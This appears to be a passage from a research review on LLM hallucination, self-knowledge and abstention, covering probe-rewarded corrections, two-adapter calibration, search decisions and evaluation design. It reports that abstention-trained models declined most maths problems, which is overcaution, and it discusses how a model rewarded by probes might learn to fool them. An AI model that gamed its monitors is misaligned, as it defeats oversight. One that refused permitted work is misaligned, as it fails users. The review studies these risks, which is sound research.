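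The complete system produced 58 per cent fewer false claims than the original model. Of this reduction, 10 percentage points came from the trained model writing fewer false claims in the first place, 13 from fixing claims after an alarm, and 35 from putting the corrections into the text, after which the model made fewer false claims in the rest of its answer. With the same alarms and inserted corrections, the untrained model made roughly 31 per cent fewer false claims, so much of the benefit does not require training.

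Without inserted corrections, the trained model averaged 63.4 factual claims per answer and the original 63.6, so it was not avoiding false claims by becoming vaguer. With the corrections, it averaged 59.1. At the chosen setting, the probes caught only 56 per cent of the false claims, and 85 per cent of their alarms were right.

If a probe scores the activity of the model being trained, the model can raise its score by making better corrections, or by changing its activity so that bad corrections score well. The second change would also make the probe useless as a monitor. Prasad and colleagues therefore ran each reply through a frozen copy of the original model and used the probes to score the copy's activity. The trained model can affect that activity only through the text it writes.

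This blocks one of the two routes to evasion, but the model could still learn to write false corrections that mislead the probes reading the frozen copy. The researchers checked for this by having Gemini grade the results, and found that the rewarded corrections had improved. The probes also chose equally good corrections when they read the trained model's own activity. But Gemini had supplied the probes' training labels, so its mistakes could affect both the probes and the grades. The researchers accept that longer training might produce evasion.

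Using a probe to reward a model for saying "I don't recognise that name" would need particular care. If the probe partly detects odd spelling, as several probes of invented names seem to, training would reward the model for rejecting odd-looking names, whether or not they appeared in its training data.

### Feeling of Knowing: when new facts spoil self-judgement

A model that judges its own knowledge well may stop doing so when developers update it. Fu and colleagues tested this by asking seven models, "Can you answer this question correctly?" and comparing the probability of "yes" with whether the model's answer was right. They then fine-tuned each model on new facts and repeated the test. They also trained the updated models to make the yes-or-no judgement.

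| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after new facts | Judgement before (AUROC) | After new facts | After judgement training too |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 20% | 22% | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.73 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 35% | 41% | 0.53 | 0.49 | 0.78 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 39% | 51% | 0.74 | 0.52 | 0.79 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 53% | 60% | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.82 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 66% | 72% | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.83 |
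| Qwen2.5-32B | 68% | 72% | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74% | 76% | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.74 |

Updating the models with new facts raised accuracy in all seven, but made six worse at judging whether they could answer a question. The 14-billion-parameter model's judgement barely improved. After the update, some models more often said they could not answer questions they then got right, while the 14- and 32-billion models more often claimed they could answer questions they got wrong. Making the threshold stricter or looser would therefore not fix both problems.

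A model's judgement of whether it recognises something may not update when the model learns new facts, because the judgement depends on a different part of the model. Fu and colleagues scrambled the name in a question, then restored the original activity one layer at a time to find which layers brought back the judgement. The effect of restoring a layer peaked about two thirds of the way through the model, whereas earlier work had located stored facts at about one third. Fine-tuning on facts mostly changed the earlier layers, and training the judgement mostly changed the later ones.

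Their remedy uses two adapters, one for facts and one for judgement, and trains them in three stages:

1. The model answers each question 32 times. When it gets one wrong, the researchers replace only the wrong words, for example "Charlotte Brontë" with "Jane Austen" in a reply about *Pride and Prejudice*, and train the fact adapter only on the answer. They save copies of the adapter as it learns.
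2. They train the judgement adapter to predict whether the model can answer each question with each saved copy. The same question can have the label "no" for an early copy and "yes" for a later one, so the adapter can't succeed by memorising which questions are easy.
3. Reinforcement learning then trains the model to reason briefly, judge whether it can answer, and give either an answer or an explanation of why it can't.

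The main rewards in the last stage are:

| Can the model answer? | Its judgement | What follows | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | "Yes" | Right answer | 2.0 |
| Yes | "Yes" | Wrong answer | −1.5 |
| Yes | "No" | Anything | −1.0 |
| No | "No" | Valid explanation | 0.5 |
| No | "No" | Invalid explanation | −0.5 |
| No | "Yes" | Right answer | −0.5 |
| No | "Yes" | Wrong answer | −2.0 |

The reward also includes small adjustments for format and length. Suppose that the model has probability p of being able to answer, and that it answers correctly when it can and otherwise explains itself well. A "yes" then earns 4p − 2 points on average and a "no" earns 0.5 − 1.5p, so the model should say "yes" when p is above about 0.45. A model that always said "no" would lose a point on every question it could answer.

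The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on 5,000 trivia questions and tested it on 1,000 others. Ordinary fine-tuning lowered accuracy on the new questions from 67 to 55 per cent, and the AUROC for the model's judgement of whether it could answer fell from 0.69 to 0.52. With the two adapters, accuracy was 69 per cent and the AUROC was 0.81. The model claimed it could answer 43 per cent of the questions it got wrong, down from 68 per cent, and denied that it could answer 18 per cent of those it got right, up from 12 per cent. These rates correspond to a rise in d′ from about 0.7 to 1.1, so the model became better at judging whether it could answer, as well as more cautious.

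A simpler method may be enough for a model that will not learn new facts. EliCal, an existing method, also gave an AUROC of 0.81 on the original Qwen model, though with lower accuracy (62 per cent). The two adapters matter more when the model keeps learning new facts. Over three rounds of new facts, a judgement adapter retrained each round kept an AUROC near 0.80. When the adapter was left unchanged after the first round, its AUROC fell to 0.75, and the share of wrong answers it marked as answerable rose from 46 to 75 per cent.

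The trained judgement is still easily distorted. On a set of trivia questions, the average probability of "yes" was 0.60. Adding a false sentence on a related subject raised it to 0.77, while accuracy fell slightly. Among 1,149 questions that the model got wrong in all 16 attempts, it was more confident about those where it had repeated the same wrong answer. An invented name made of familiar words could have the same effect, but the study did not test invented names.

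The method also doesn't help every model. Two Llama 2 models learned the new answers, but their judgement stayed at chance after training. On SelfAware, a benchmark that includes unanswerable questions, the two-adapter model had a higher AUROC than the original (0.81 against 0.77), but it correctly said "no" to only 70 per cent of the questions it couldn't answer, compared with 90 per cent for the original. It had become more likely to answer, which made it worse at declining at its ordinary threshold.

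### What abstention training can cost

A model trained to abstain on some subjects may also abstain on very different ones. Llama 3.1 8B correctly answers 83 per cent of the school maths problems in GSM8K. Wei and colleagues report that after fine-tuning on factual questions with "I don't know" labels, it declined 91 per cent of the maths problems and answered 2 per cent correctly. With TruthRL, the model avoided this and answered 85 per cent correctly. Gao and colleagues found that a Llama model fine-tuned with such labels similarly declined 88 per cent of multiple-choice science questions.

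Average scores can hide the same damage to obscure real entities. Suppose a model gives 100 right answers before training, eight of them about obscure people, and 95 afterwards. If all five lost answers were about obscure people, the model has lost most of what it could usefully say about them, but its average score is the same as if it had lost five answers about film stars.

If the invented names in the training set look invented, the model can learn to reject strange spellings rather than names it doesn't recognise. It would then still accept realistic invented names and doubt real places such as Vanuatu. To prevent this, developers can also train the model to say so when it doesn't recognise an obscure real name, and to answer normally about odd-looking names that it does know.

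A model that learns to reject a name when asked whether the thing exists may still accept the name when asked where the thing is. GPT-OSS 20B already behaves this way on PhantomBench, so more training on existence questions would do little to help it. Training on several kinds of question about each name, with consistent answers, would address the weakness more directly.

Abstention may not carry over in the other direction either. The Llama model fine-tuned with "I don't know" labels abstained on 18 per cent of the full benchmark, but on only 6 per cent of questions that name two possible answers, such as "Which is larger, A or B?" An existence question also has two possible answers, "yes" and "no". TruthRL abstained on 15 per cent of the comparison questions and answered 17 per cent wrongly, compared with 44 per cent wrong for the fine-tuned model.

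### Searching instead of abstaining

A model with a search tool can look up a name it doesn't recognise and base its reply on what it finds. But it still has to judge whether its memory is good enough to answer without searching.

Pathirage and Srijomkwan (2026), in *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?*, tested this decision in commercial models with their makers' search tools. They wrote 200 multiple-choice questions about news from November 2025, which they believed was after the models' training cutoffs, and 200 about widely known facts. Every question included the option to answer that there was not enough information.

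OpenAI's GPT-5 mini and xAI's Grok 4 Fast searched on at least 90 per cent of the news questions and only 1 per cent of the others. Mistral Small searched on 20 per cent of the news questions and got 38 of those 39 right. It abstained on 90 of the other 152 news questions, though a search would probably have given it the answer.

The wording of a question partly explains whether a model searches. More than half of the news questions contained a time cue such as "2025" or "recent", compared with one of the 200 familiar questions. GPT-5 mini searched on 98 per cent of the news questions with a cue and 82 per cent of those without. The figures were 99 and 77 per cent for Grok, and 34 and 2 per cent for Mistral. A question about an obscure village rarely contains a date, so a model that relies on such cues may answer it from memory when it should search.

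The comparison between products is rough. Grok and Mistral received an instruction that discouraged needless searches, but GPT-5 mini did not because of a coding error. The researchers could not tell when Gemini searched or interpret the results for Claude 3.5 Haiku, an older model. The familiar questions were also so easy that every model got at least 98 per cent right, so the study doesn't show how models respond to questions about things they have only partly learned.

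### Testing for better judgement

An evaluation of abstention training should include invented names, real things newer than the training cutoff, obscure real entities the model could describe before abstention training, and obscure real entities it couldn't. Each name should appear both in questions that ask whether the thing exists and in questions that assume it does.

The evaluators should then ask every question again and tell the model to answer even if it is unsure. If it now gives correct facts about things it had declined to discuss, the training has hidden knowledge that the model still has, as in the collapsed models that were still right at least 94 per cent of the time. *Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?* (2025) uses two passes of this kind. It also varies the instructions in the first pass to make the same model refuse more or less often, and checks that its measure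 of good refusal stays steady when only the model's readiness to refuse changes.

Suppose that before training, a model accepts 80 of 100 obscure real entities that it has some memory of, and 40 of 100 invented ones. After training, it accepts only 10 of the invented ones. If it now accepts 43 of the real ones, its d′ is still about 1.1, and the training has only made it abstain more. If it accepts 75, its d′ has risen to about 2.0, and it has become better at telling real entities from invented ones. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.8 improved on factual questions mainly by abstaining when uncertain. That could reflect either change, because a better-chosen threshold can raise a net score even if the model is no better at telling the two apart.
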